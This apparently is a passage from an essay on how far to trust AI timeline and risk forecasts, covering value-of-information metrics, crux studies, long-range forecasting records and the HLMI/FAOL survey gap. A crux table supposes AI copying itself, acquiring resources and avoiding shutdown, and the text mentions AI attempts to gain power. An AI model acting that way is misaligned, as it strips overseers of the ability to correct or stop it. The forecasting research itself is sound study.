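Suppose, for example, that one researcher gives HLMI by 2040 a 30% chance and another gives it 5%. Both think AI has an even chance of reaching a certain benchmark score next year. The first would move to 50% if AI reached the score and to 10% if it didn't, while the second would stay at 5% either way. The gap between them would be 45 points after a success and 5 points after a failure. That averages 25 points, the same as the gap now, so neither has reason to expect the result to bring them closer together.

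A person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If two people agree on the chance of the milestone, and the one with the higher estimate of HLMI would still have it whether or not the milestone is reached, the gap they expect between their later estimates must equal the gap now.

An early milestone can bring experts who disagree closer together only if they differ on how likely it is but agree on what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they will agree almost completely about the risk, whether or not the growth has happened.

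The writer Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. If so, questions about usefulness would test the two groups' predictions more fairly than benchmarks do. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 results largely support his suggestion, except that revenue grew faster than even people with short timelines expected.

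### What makes a milestone informative

A milestone is *informative* about HLMI if learning whether it happened would substantially change a person's estimate. Suppose someone gives HLMI by 2040 a 30% chance and a milestone a 50% chance. The milestone is informative if their HLMI estimate would rise to 50% if it happened and fall to 10% if it didn't. It is not very informative if the estimate would only rise to 35% or fall to 25%. In both cases the two possible estimates must average 30%, the person's current estimate, because the milestone is equally likely to happen or not.

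The Forecasting Research Institute measures this as *value of information*. The calculation starts with a measure of how uncertain a person is when they give an event probability p:

U(p) = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

This uncertainty is zero when p is 0% or 100%, and highest at 50%. The value of a milestone is the expected reduction in that uncertainty. Dividing this value by the person's present uncertainty gives a percentage, where 100% means the milestone would settle the distant question. The next table applies the formula to someone whose p is 30%.

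| Chance of the milestone | HLMI by 2040 if it happens | HLMI by 2040 if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 25% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| 2% | 90% | 29% | 3% |

The last milestone would be dramatic if it happened, but it probably won't, so on average it is much less informative than the one in the middle row. A task that everybody expects AI to master next year can't be very informative either, because its success would only confirm what people already believed.

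The tasks in the AI Impacts surveys cover a wide range of skills, which is useful for judging general accuracy, but they were not chosen for their value of information. AI's success at poker or at sorting lists, for example, may not have changed anyone's predicted date for HLMI. Accurate predictions about such tasks could therefore show that an expert understands AI without showing that the expert is right about the points on which dates for HLMI depend.

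### Conditional trees

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that forecasters of extreme risks have only "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find better ones by asking experts. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Interviewers first asked each person for the probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They then asked for events, at least 10% likely, that would greatly change this estimate. An expert might name one event for 2030 and then another whose probability depended on whether the first had happened, so the answers could branch, which is why the method is called "conditional trees".

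The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 questions with definite criteria, and eight superforecasters said how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate. The researchers compared these questions with the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the final comparison were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025).

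| Question | Where it came from | Uncertainty about extinction removed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes, movement, internet access, housing or work, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success in aligning superhuman AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
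| A long-standing bet on whether a machine will pass a Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Machines match human intelligence | Platforms | 0.14% |

Even the best question, which may not resolve until 2050, left more than 93% of the uncertainty. These superforecasters learned almost nothing about extinction from the familiar tests of whether a machine can match a person. The same tests might still be useful for predicting when HLMI will arrive, since they are much closer to it in subject. The study did not cover HLMI dates, but its method would work for those too.

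The study had only eight raters, who had to judge small probabilities of remote events quickly. The experts tended to find questions about advanced capabilities and alignment more informative, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. But McCaslin and colleagues point out that all their experts were highly concerned about AI and all their superforecasters were relatively sceptical. The study therefore can't show whether the difference came from their professions or from their existing views. Finding good questions was also laborious, though the researchers suggest that shorter interviews, language models or paid crowds could reduce the work.

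In a Forecasting Research Institute summary, experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI caused a serious but limited disaster first. One reader objected that such a disaster might frighten governments into acting, and so reduce the danger. But the disaster would also be evidence that dangerous AI exists, even if the reaction to it made people safer, so whether an event raises or lowers a forecast doesn't show what the event itself causes. The same problem affects AI milestones. A breakthrough could make an expert expect HLMI sooner, unless the expert also thought it would lead governments to restrict further research.

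Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since opened the project to the public. Anyone can forecast the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators, and say how each indicator would change their answer.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute looked for milestones that would bring two opposed groups closer to agreement about AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the earlier tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. Rosenberg and colleagues had the groups debate in writing and in about 35 moderated video calls, and search for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant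 spent 31.

Both camps' estimates barely moved. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried camp's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited new interest in AI policy, not the sceptics' arguments. Each camp could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

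The participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising ones. The table shows median answers for several of them, using the study's short names for the first three. The medians in each row can come from different people, so they may not average out as one person's answers would.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: worried / sceptical | Worried camp's risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not |
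|---|---|---|---|
| "AI coding" | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| "AI solving novel math problems" | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| "AI writes AI" | 10% / 2% | 30% / 21% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
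| Respected alignment researchers change their views on risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their views on risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.00% / 0.02% |

On the coding question, which resembles many early milestones, the two camps gave almost the same chance of success, and the typical sceptic would have held the same view of risk whatever the outcome. On new mathematical problems, the sceptics gave a higher chance of success than the worried camp did. We would therefore learn little about which camp to believe on catastrophe by ranking these 22 people on their coding and mathematics forecasts.

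Of all the questions, the one about copying and shutdown would be expected to reduce disagreement between the camps the most, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair of opponents, or by about 5%. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration of dangerous abilities. Several more years without such a demonstration would reassure the worried camp.

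Individual participants could find better questions for themselves. The answer to their best question would remove about 5% of the uncertainty for the median worried participant and about 10% for the median sceptic. But the two camps mostly chose different questions. The worried camp cared more about alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and attempts by AI to gain power. Both camps also put great weight on whether people they respected would change their minds. They might simply follow their peers, but Rosenberg and colleagues think they would more likely take a change of mind as a sign of important new evidence.

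Some of this was unavoidable, because someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%. If they did, the average of their possible future estimates would exceed 0.1%. The period to 2030 is also short compared with the 70 years that follow. For the worried camp, by far the most informative question was about explosive economic growth by 2070. Its answer would remove about 9% of the median worried participant's uncertainty. Milestones that are more informative about the distant future may also take longer to resolve, which makes them less useful to anyone who has to choose between experts now.

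The Forecasting Research Institute suggested that no single question is likely to reduce a large disagreement much, because people who had such a question would already disagree less. But Alice and Bob disagree sharply and have a nearly perfect crux. The subject of the disagreement better explains the study's result. The two camps mostly disagreed about what would follow from powerful AI, and few events before 2030 could show which camp was right.

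Most of the study's questions will resolve in 2030, as will another set from the 2022 tournament. One of the tournament questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If a reader starts out trusting both groups equally and judges them only on this question, a yes would raise their trust in the experts' forecast from 50% to 90%. A no, which both groups expect, would lower it only to 48%.

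## From a few years ahead to several decades ahead

Most of the AI forecasts old enough to score concerned events that experts expected within ten years. In the latest survey, the middle date for HLMI was 18 years away and that for FAOL was 74 years away. Trusting those dates because of the early record means assuming that forecasting skill lasts over much longer horizons, and AI forecasts provide almost no test of this. In 2016, respondents put only three of the 32 milestones more than 20 years ahead. AI has met one of them, the Putnam competition, about 25 years earlier than forecast, which is a large error but only one outcome. Most of the evidence on long-range forecasting has to come from politics, economics and older technologies.

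### Why old predictions are hard to learn from

In a 2019 study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Luke Muehlhauser tried to check how decades of long-range forecasts had turned out, but he could learn little from them. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives his reasons. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Few forecasters stated probabilities, so someone who was right half the time might have been well calibrated or wildly overconfident. There is also rarely a baseline to show whether the predictions were easy.

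Muehlhauser commissioned a study of several hundred old forecasts, but he advises against drawing major conclusions from it. One forecast from 1975 described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. Open Philanthropy explains that the scorers marked it as 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. The scorers had treated a statement about 1985 as a prediction of when the stations would first have the antennas.

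The AI Impacts surveys avoid some of these problems because respondents give probabilities and the questions include written definitions. But the surveys are too recent for their long-range predictions to have been tested.

### Political forecasts up to five years ahead

In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts' accuracy declined slightly for forecasts about five years ahead. The book is the usual source for the stronger claim that expert forecasts become worthless after about five years, and Tetlock himself later wrote that his experts' accuracy declined towards chance at that distance. The next table converts the book's scores, as given by Open Philanthropy, into more familiar units.

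| Forecasts | Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, usually 3–5 years ahead | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, usually 3–5 years ahead | 14 points | 13% |

Neither group predicted much of the variation even one to two years ahead, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The experts' slight advantage in discrimination had disappeared by three to five years, which is mild evidence against the premise that an early lead lasts. But the book had almost no data on forecasts of ten years or more, so it can't show what happens to skill over several decades.

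### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

Tetlock had also collected longer forecasts, the last of which could be scored only in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyses predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about what would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power after a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, because nuclear status and borders change slowly and for reasons that scholars have studied.

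The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate rule assigns every case a probability equal to the actual frequency of change in that period. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so the rule is a demanding baseline.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
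| **Borders:** experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

All the forecasters' scores get worse the further ahead they predict, partly because more countries change over 25 years than over five, so there is more to get wrong. Comparing the forecasters with the base-rate rule allows for this. The nuclear experts' skill lasted well, and at 25 years their error was half that of the rule. On borders, the forecasters' skill mostly faded, from a third less error than the rule at five years to about an eighth less at 25.

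Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy declines more slowly among forecasters who do better early on. This is close to the premise that early skill lasts, but two subjects are little evidence for it. The five-year results would also have given a reader almost no basis for choosing whom to trust about the next 20 years. At that point the nuclear experts led the non-experts by only 0.01 and tied with the base-rate rule. Only one of the 42 five-year nuclear questions had come true by its deadline, the 1997 question about Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998.

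The nuclear experts seem to have had specific knowledge to draw on. One wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea tested its first weapon nine years later. Tetlock and colleagues think forecasters might reach similar judgements by asking a few questions: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its existence, and whether allies or sanctions could stop it. Border changes have no equally clear prerequisites.

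Whether experts can forecast HLMI decades ahead depends largely on whether it is more like a nuclear weapon or a border change. AI systems need chips, data and money, which researchers can track. But there is no agreed list of what HLMI requires, whereas nuclear experts know what a bomb requires. AI experts may therefore be able to forecast the inputs decades ahead and still be unable to say when they will be enough for HLMI.

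The study has serious weaknesses, which its researchers acknowledge. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. All the nuclear successes involved three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Sceptics can also say that the researchers picked easy questions from a calm period. The experts kept their lead when the researchers counted only the countries that went nuclear, or added other countries under suspicion, so their lead doesn't come only from dismissing countries like Sweden. The study shows that skill over 25 years is possible, but it can't show how common that skill is.

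Averaging many people's forecasts helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. This is a reason to trust the AI Impacts dates more, since they are group forecasts, but averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares.

The same forecasters also gave probabilities for nuclear war. The proliferation experts put the chance of war within ten years at 5% and the non-experts put it at 13%, so the experts scored better when no war came. But the two groups nearly agreed over longer periods, with estimates of 29% and 30% for 50 years and 40% and 42% for 100 years. Knowing which group had the better record would therefore barely change anyone's estimate for 2097. If war had come in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts (lower is better).

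Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether people's long-range answers fitted their short-range ones. If an event has the same chance f of happening in every period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening within T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If the chance per year stays constant, a 10% chance within five years becomes 41% within 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than this, and the nuclear experts came closest to it. Grace and colleagues did not find this pattern for HLMI in their 2016 survey. Respondents as a group gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and 50% within 45, whereas a constant chance would give 41% over those five nine-year periods. A faster rise makes sense for a technology whose advances build on one another, but it doesn't show that the starting figure is right.

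### Longer questions and longer waits

Two ways of comparing forecast accuracy over different time spans are easy to confuse. One compares questions that resolve soon with questions that resolve much later. The other compares early and late forecasts on the same question. They can give opposite results, as these invented Brier scores show.

| | Five years before the answer | One month before the answer |
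|---|---|---|
| Will a stable country change its borders? | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Will a closely fought bill pass next month? | Not yet asked | 0.22 |
| **Average** | **0.08** | **0.12** |

Forecasts on the border question become more accurate as the date approaches. Distant forecasts look more accurate in the averages across questions, but that is because the only question open five years ahead was an easy one.

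Real data show the same difficulty. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav analysed forecasts on Metaculus and on PredictionBook, a site where people record predictions. On both sites, forecasts on the same question were more accurate when less time remained. When different questions were compared, it was unclear from the Metaculus data whether forecasts were more accurate on shorter-term questions, and the PredictionBook data did not show that they were.

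Forecasts of a given event unsurprisingly become more accurate as it approaches, because new information rules out some possibilities. This suggests that people will predict the date of HLMI more accurately in 2035 than they do now. But using the accuracy of StarCraft forecasts to judge HLMI forecasts means comparing different events. Accuracy then depends on how predictable each event is as well as how far away it is, and the more distant event can be more predictable.

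Charles Dillon studied the same two sites for Rethink Priorities and found that people tended to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve as yes, more so at longer horizons. If people did the same with AI, their distant dates would be too early. But many questions on these sites are about whether something unusual will happen by a deadline, and AI has reached some milestones earlier than predicted, so the tendency is not universal. Most of the forecasts in Dillon's *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* were also made only one to ten years ahead, mostly toward the short end of that range. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* found only eight questions for which Metaculus' accuracy could be measured five years before the answer was known.

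Results from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's later forecasting tournament, are more encouraging about selected forecasters. According to Open Philanthropy, ordinary participants were close to chance about 375 days before a question closed, while superforecasters did much better than chance and were roughly as accurate as at 125 days. Muehlhauser says this is compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods. However, the data only extend to about a year, and respondents to AI surveys are not superforecasters.

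Forecasters can lose their calibration when they look only slightly further ahead. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics, examines forecasts of American economic growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. Each forecaster gave probabilities for a set of ranges, and the researchers used these to estimate how large an error that person expected. They then divided the actual squared error by the expected squared error. A ratio of 1 means that forecasters judged their own uncertainty correctly.

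For forecasts made one to two years ahead, the average ratio of actual to expected squared errors was between 2 and 4, so actual errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as forecasters expected. For forecasts made less than a year ahead, the ratio was below 1, so forecasters were slightly too cautious. The evidence of overconfidence is strongest for growth forecasts made more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the margins of error always include 1, which would mean forecasters judged their uncertainty correctly.

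The respondents to AI Digest's survey were forecasting one year ahead, and their 80% ranges for benchmarks contained the answer about 80% of the time. That calibration may not carry over to longer-range AI forecasts, because in economics, people who judged their uncertainty well one year ahead were already overconfident two years ahead. Averaging the forecasts of people who disagree gives the AI Impacts curves a wide spread of dates, which partly protects them from overconfidence, but an individual expert's narrow range for HLMI lacks that protection, even if the expert has a good record.

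### How regular technical progress is

AI may be easier to forecast over decades than politics. Grace and colleagues gave this as a reason for optimism in their 2017 paper on the 2016 survey, citing *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016) by the complexity researchers J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond. That paper models the costs of 53 technologies, including computer hardware and solar panels. Such costs often fall by a fairly steady percentage each year, with random variation around the trend.

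Let y be the logarithm of performance, or of how far costs have fallen. In the simplest version of the model,

next year's y = this year's y + μ + random shock

where μ is average yearly progress and K is the typical size of the shocks. A forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes and extends the trend for t years. Two things then go wrong:

- New shocks accumulate. Each has variance K², so t of them add a variance of K²t.
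- The estimate of μ is slightly off. Its variance is K²/m, and extending the trend for t years multiplies the error by t, which adds a variance of K²t²/m.

Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the variances add:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (t + t²/m)

With six past changes, the bracket is 5 + 25/6 = 9.2 at five years and 30 + 900/6 = 180 at 30 years. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 4.4 times as large at 30 years as at five (√(180/9.2)). Six yearly changes require seven annual measurements. With only six measurements, there are five changes, and the ratio rises to about 4.6.

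Whether that is encouraging depends on how one measures the error. The next table gives errors in years of progress, on the assumption that a typical shock is as large as an average year's progress.

| Years ahead | Error with 6 past changes | As a share of the distance | Error with 30 past changes | As a share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 years | 61% | 2.4 years | 48% |
| 10 | 5.2 years | 52% | 3.7 years | 37% |
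| 30 | 13.4 years | 45% | 7.7 years | 26% |

As forecasts reach further ahead, their error grows in years but shrinks as a share of the time ahead, because years of fast and slow progress partly cancel out. An expert who follows a sound trend could therefore be proportionately more accurate about an outcome 30 years away than about next year's milestone. This is the strongest argument for trusting distant forecasts despite a mediocre early record. Even then, with an error of 13 years either way, an outcome forecast for 2042 could arrive anywhere from 2029 to 2055.

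Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from the data available at past dates and comparing them with what followed. The errors fitted the model well once it allowed for good years following good years more often than chance, which makes errors larger than the simple formula implies. The test covers technologies with long cost records, and those tend to be ones that succeeded.

Applying the model to HLMI is harder than applying it to solar panel prices, because no single number measures progress towards doing every task. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release. With two past changes as data, the error at 30 years would be 73% of the distance, or 22 years. Sarma and colleagues do think that trends in computing power and in the returns from larger models are regular enough to inform near-term decisions.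 But those trends measure what goes into AI. Turning them into a date for HLMI also requires knowing what level is enough, and the formula leaves out that uncertainty.

### Predictions about AI since 1958

AI researchers made dated predictions long before the surveys began, and the most famous pair allows a small test of the argument. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics valued. They expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, which is nearly FAOL but without the condition on cost.

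The chess prediction had failed by 1968. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years late. In 1968 that failure would have been a good reason to doubt Simon's date of 1985 for all human work, which also proved too early. But people remember these predictions because they failed so clearly, and they came from two enthusiasts, not a survey of the profession. They also expected progress too soon, while most of the wrong forecasts about language and mathematics since 2021 have expected it too late.

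For *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala took 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI from a collection of 257 statements about AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of when that was. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts. If both findings held, there would be little reason to think that experts' distant dates reflect special knowledge.

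The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts found in 2016 that the public data did not record who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used described how a prediction was justified, including whether it appealed to expert authority. They accepted the correction, which removes that evidence against experts but does not show that experts did better.

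The clustering at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column. It looks like Platt's law, the habit of predicting that AI is a comfortable distance away. Selection could also explain some of the clustering, since someone who expects AI in two centuries has little reason to publish a date. The statements came from books, articles and interviews. A survey that asks everyone the same question reduces this problem.

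### Correcting a distant date by an early error

If a prediction of an early milestone was wrong, readers can correct a more distant date by the same number of years (a *fixed shift*) or in the same proportion (a *proportional shift*). Simon's chess milestone took 39 years instead of ten. Adding the 29-year delay to 1985, his date for machines doing all human work, gives 2014, which has already passed without that happening. Multiplying his 20-year forecast by 3.9 instead gives 2043, which is close to the latest survey's date for HLMI, probably by coincidence.

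The next table applies both corrections to the latest dates, 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, measured from 2024. The errors in the top two rows are invented. The last row uses the Putnam milestone, with its time rounded to ten years.

| Early error | HLMI, fixed | HLMI, proportional | FAOL, fixed | FAOL, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 10 years, took 6 | 2038 | 2035 | 2094 | 2068 |
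| Forecast 5 years, took 10 | 2047 | 2060 | 2103 | 2172 |
| Forecast 35 years, took 10 | 2017 | 2029 | 2073 | 2045 |

Shifting the HLMI forecast by the full Putnam error, in years, would put HLMI in 2017, which is absurd. The Putnam error is also an unfair choice, because nobody can yet calculate the same error for distant milestones that AI hasn't met.

Which correction is appropriate depends on why the experts were wrong. Suppose a task requires a level L of capability, AI is now at level s, and it advances by r a year. Then

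years until the task is feasible = (L − s) / r

An expert who hasn't noticed recent results puts s too low, which makes every predicted date late by the same number of years, so the correction is a fixed shift. An expert who underestimates r makes every predicted wait too long by the same factor, so the correction is proportional. If the expert misjudged L, the difficulty of one particular task, their HLMI forecast needs no correction, because the error applies only to that task.

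Milestones at two or more distances are needed to tell whether forecasts are off by a fixed number of years or by a fixed proportion. If tasks forecast to take four years took three, and tasks forecast to take ten took nine, a fixed error of one year would fit. If the ten-year tasks took seven and a half, a proportional error of 25% would fit better. The 2016 milestones provide little of this evidence because they are clustered at around ten years and many of them remain open.

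Correcting a forecast is easiest to defend when forecasters have repeatedly made the same error in predicting the same quantity. In *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, Dixon studied forecasts by Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research from 1992 to 2023, at horizons of up to ten years. The institute's forecasts of economic growth were too high on average, by a statistically significant amount, so a reader could reasonably lower the next one a little.

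Errors that change direction between subjects give no such guidance. In Tetlock's study, the nuclear experts' 25-year forecasts overestimated the frequency of change by about 4 percentage points, while the border experts' forecasts underestimated it by about 4. The margins of error around both figures reach zero. But if the figures are right, lowering the border forecasts to correct for the nuclear experts' overestimate would double the border forecasts' bias to 8 points. Even within the nuclear forecasts, the bias was about +1 point at five years and −1 at ten, so neither figure would have helped predict the +4 at 25.

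The 2016 AI forecasts have the same problem, since respondents predicted language and coding milestones too late and game milestones too early. Correcting the HLMI date for the first error would move it earlier, and correcting it for the second would move it later. Neither correction is clearly right if physical abilities arrive last, and three robot tasks are too few to settle the question.

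## Whether the distant forecasts agree with each other

Accurate predictions of early milestones are a reason to trust a distant forecast only if that forecast is definite, and AI researchers have given two different dates for machines surpassing people at everything. In every wave of the AI Impacts survey, they predicted that full automation of labour (FAOL) would come more than fifty years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the two questions describe nearly the same event.

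| Wave | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | 50% date for FAOL | Years away | Gap in years | FAOL's distance divided by HLMI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 | 56 | 4.1 |

The sources differ slightly on two of these dates. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 forecast for full automation of labour as 2136 in one place and 2138 in another, and Portfolio gives the 2022 forecast for high-level machine intelligence as 2059.

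The gap between the two forecasts is now smaller in years than in any earlier wave, but this doesn't show that they are converging. Both dates have come closer, and FAOL is now about four times as far away as HLMI, compared with less than three times in 2016. The table also shows the forecast distance to HLMI falling from 45 years to 18, which counts against a simple version of Platt's law in which respondents always place HLMI the same number of years away.

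### Why the two dates should be close

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, since a job is made up of tasks. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. It could even arrive earlier, because HLMI also covers tasks that nobody does for a living, and FAOL requires only that the machines "could be built". For any year t, then,

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

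The 2023 answers break this rule. The group forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Adamczewski (2024) recalculated the FAOL curve by the same method in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that it reached 20% only in 2051. The FAOL forecast for 2047 was therefore at least 30 percentage points below the HLMI forecast, so either the FAOL forecast was too low or the HLMI forecast was too high.

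*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants answered about HLMI and others about FAOL, so no respondent had to contradict themselves to produce this result. AI Impacts divided them at random, and 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL are far too many for chance to explain a gap of 69 years, so the questions must have caused it. The split also means that nobody knows what a typical respondent would say after seeing both questions, and many might change one of their answers.

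Some descriptions of the survey make the gap look more reasonable than it is. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is the older, looser definition from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), whose median respondent gave even odds of reaching it around 2040–2050. Under that definition, a long delay between automating most professions and automating all of them would make sense. The AI Impacts definition already covers every task, so the same reasoning can't explain the gap in its survey.

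### What might explain the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the difference, though they point to several ways the questions differ. Portfolio reports that the difference was still unexplained in the 2024 wave.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. People answering about FAOL could allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI research. But suppose that such a disruption would rule out full automation by 2047, and that otherwise its chance is the 50% given for HLMI. To bring the FAOL forecast down to 20%, the chance of disruption, d, would have to satisfy

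(1 − d) × 50% = 20%

which makes d 60%. Respondents would have to think a disaster for science more likely than not within 24 years. The missing instruction may explain a few years of the gap, but hardly most of it.

People may also understand "task" and "occupation" differently. A task can suggest something small and well defined, like an item in an AI benchmark, while an occupation brings to mind responsibility, customers, regulation and employers who are slow to change. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect people to have AI that does everything better and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Slow adoption would explain the gap between the two dates, but respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. If those answering about FAOL allowed for slow adoption anyway, they were forecasting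 a different event from the one defined in the question.

The order of the questions could also matter, because respondents date FAOL straight after dating a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. Considering that job first should help them, since all jobs are automatable exactly when the last one is. Among respondents who gave years, the typical wait for the last job fell by about 32 years between 2022 and 2023, and the wait for FAOL fell by about 38, compared with only 12 for HLMI. The margins of error on the first two figures are wide, but the pattern is consistent with people basing their FAOL date on the hardest job they could think of.

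If the HLMI group thought about typical tasks because nobody had asked them for the hardest one, the FAOL date is more carefully considered than the HLMI date. However, the jobs that respondents named in 2023 give some reason to doubt the FAOL date. The largest category was computing and mathematics, followed by science, health care and management. Many of these AI researchers apparently expected work close to their own to be automated last, and coding is one of the fields in which the 2016 respondents were too cautious.

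The request to name a last job can't fully explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because a similar gap appears in the forecasts for surgeons, which AI Impacts asked about before making that request. In 2016, respondents expected machines to be able to replace surgeons by 2053, eight years before HLMI. By 2023 the date for surgeons had moved later and HLMI had moved to 2047, so one group of researchers expected machines to do every task before another group expected them to do surgery. The word "occupation", or picturing a real job, seems to push dates later. AI Impacts could test this by putting the FAOL question to a random group without asking about other occupations first.

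### Asking for a year or for a probability

The format of the question also changes the answer. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for HLMI was 2040 under one format and 2057 under another. Those dates come from fitted curves, but the raw answers, which Adamczewski also published, show the same effect. For each of four groups, the next table gives the median estimate of the chance of each event within 20 years (by 2043).

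| | Asked for the year | Asked for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% | 30% |
| FAOL | Below 10% | 2% |

The top-left figure means that the median researcher gave a 50% chance within 20 years. In the group below, the median researcher gave a 10% chance within 40 years, so their estimate for 20 years must be below 10%. The estimated chance that machines will outdo people at everything by 2043 therefore ranges from 2% to 50%, depending on which of four questions a researcher happened to receive.

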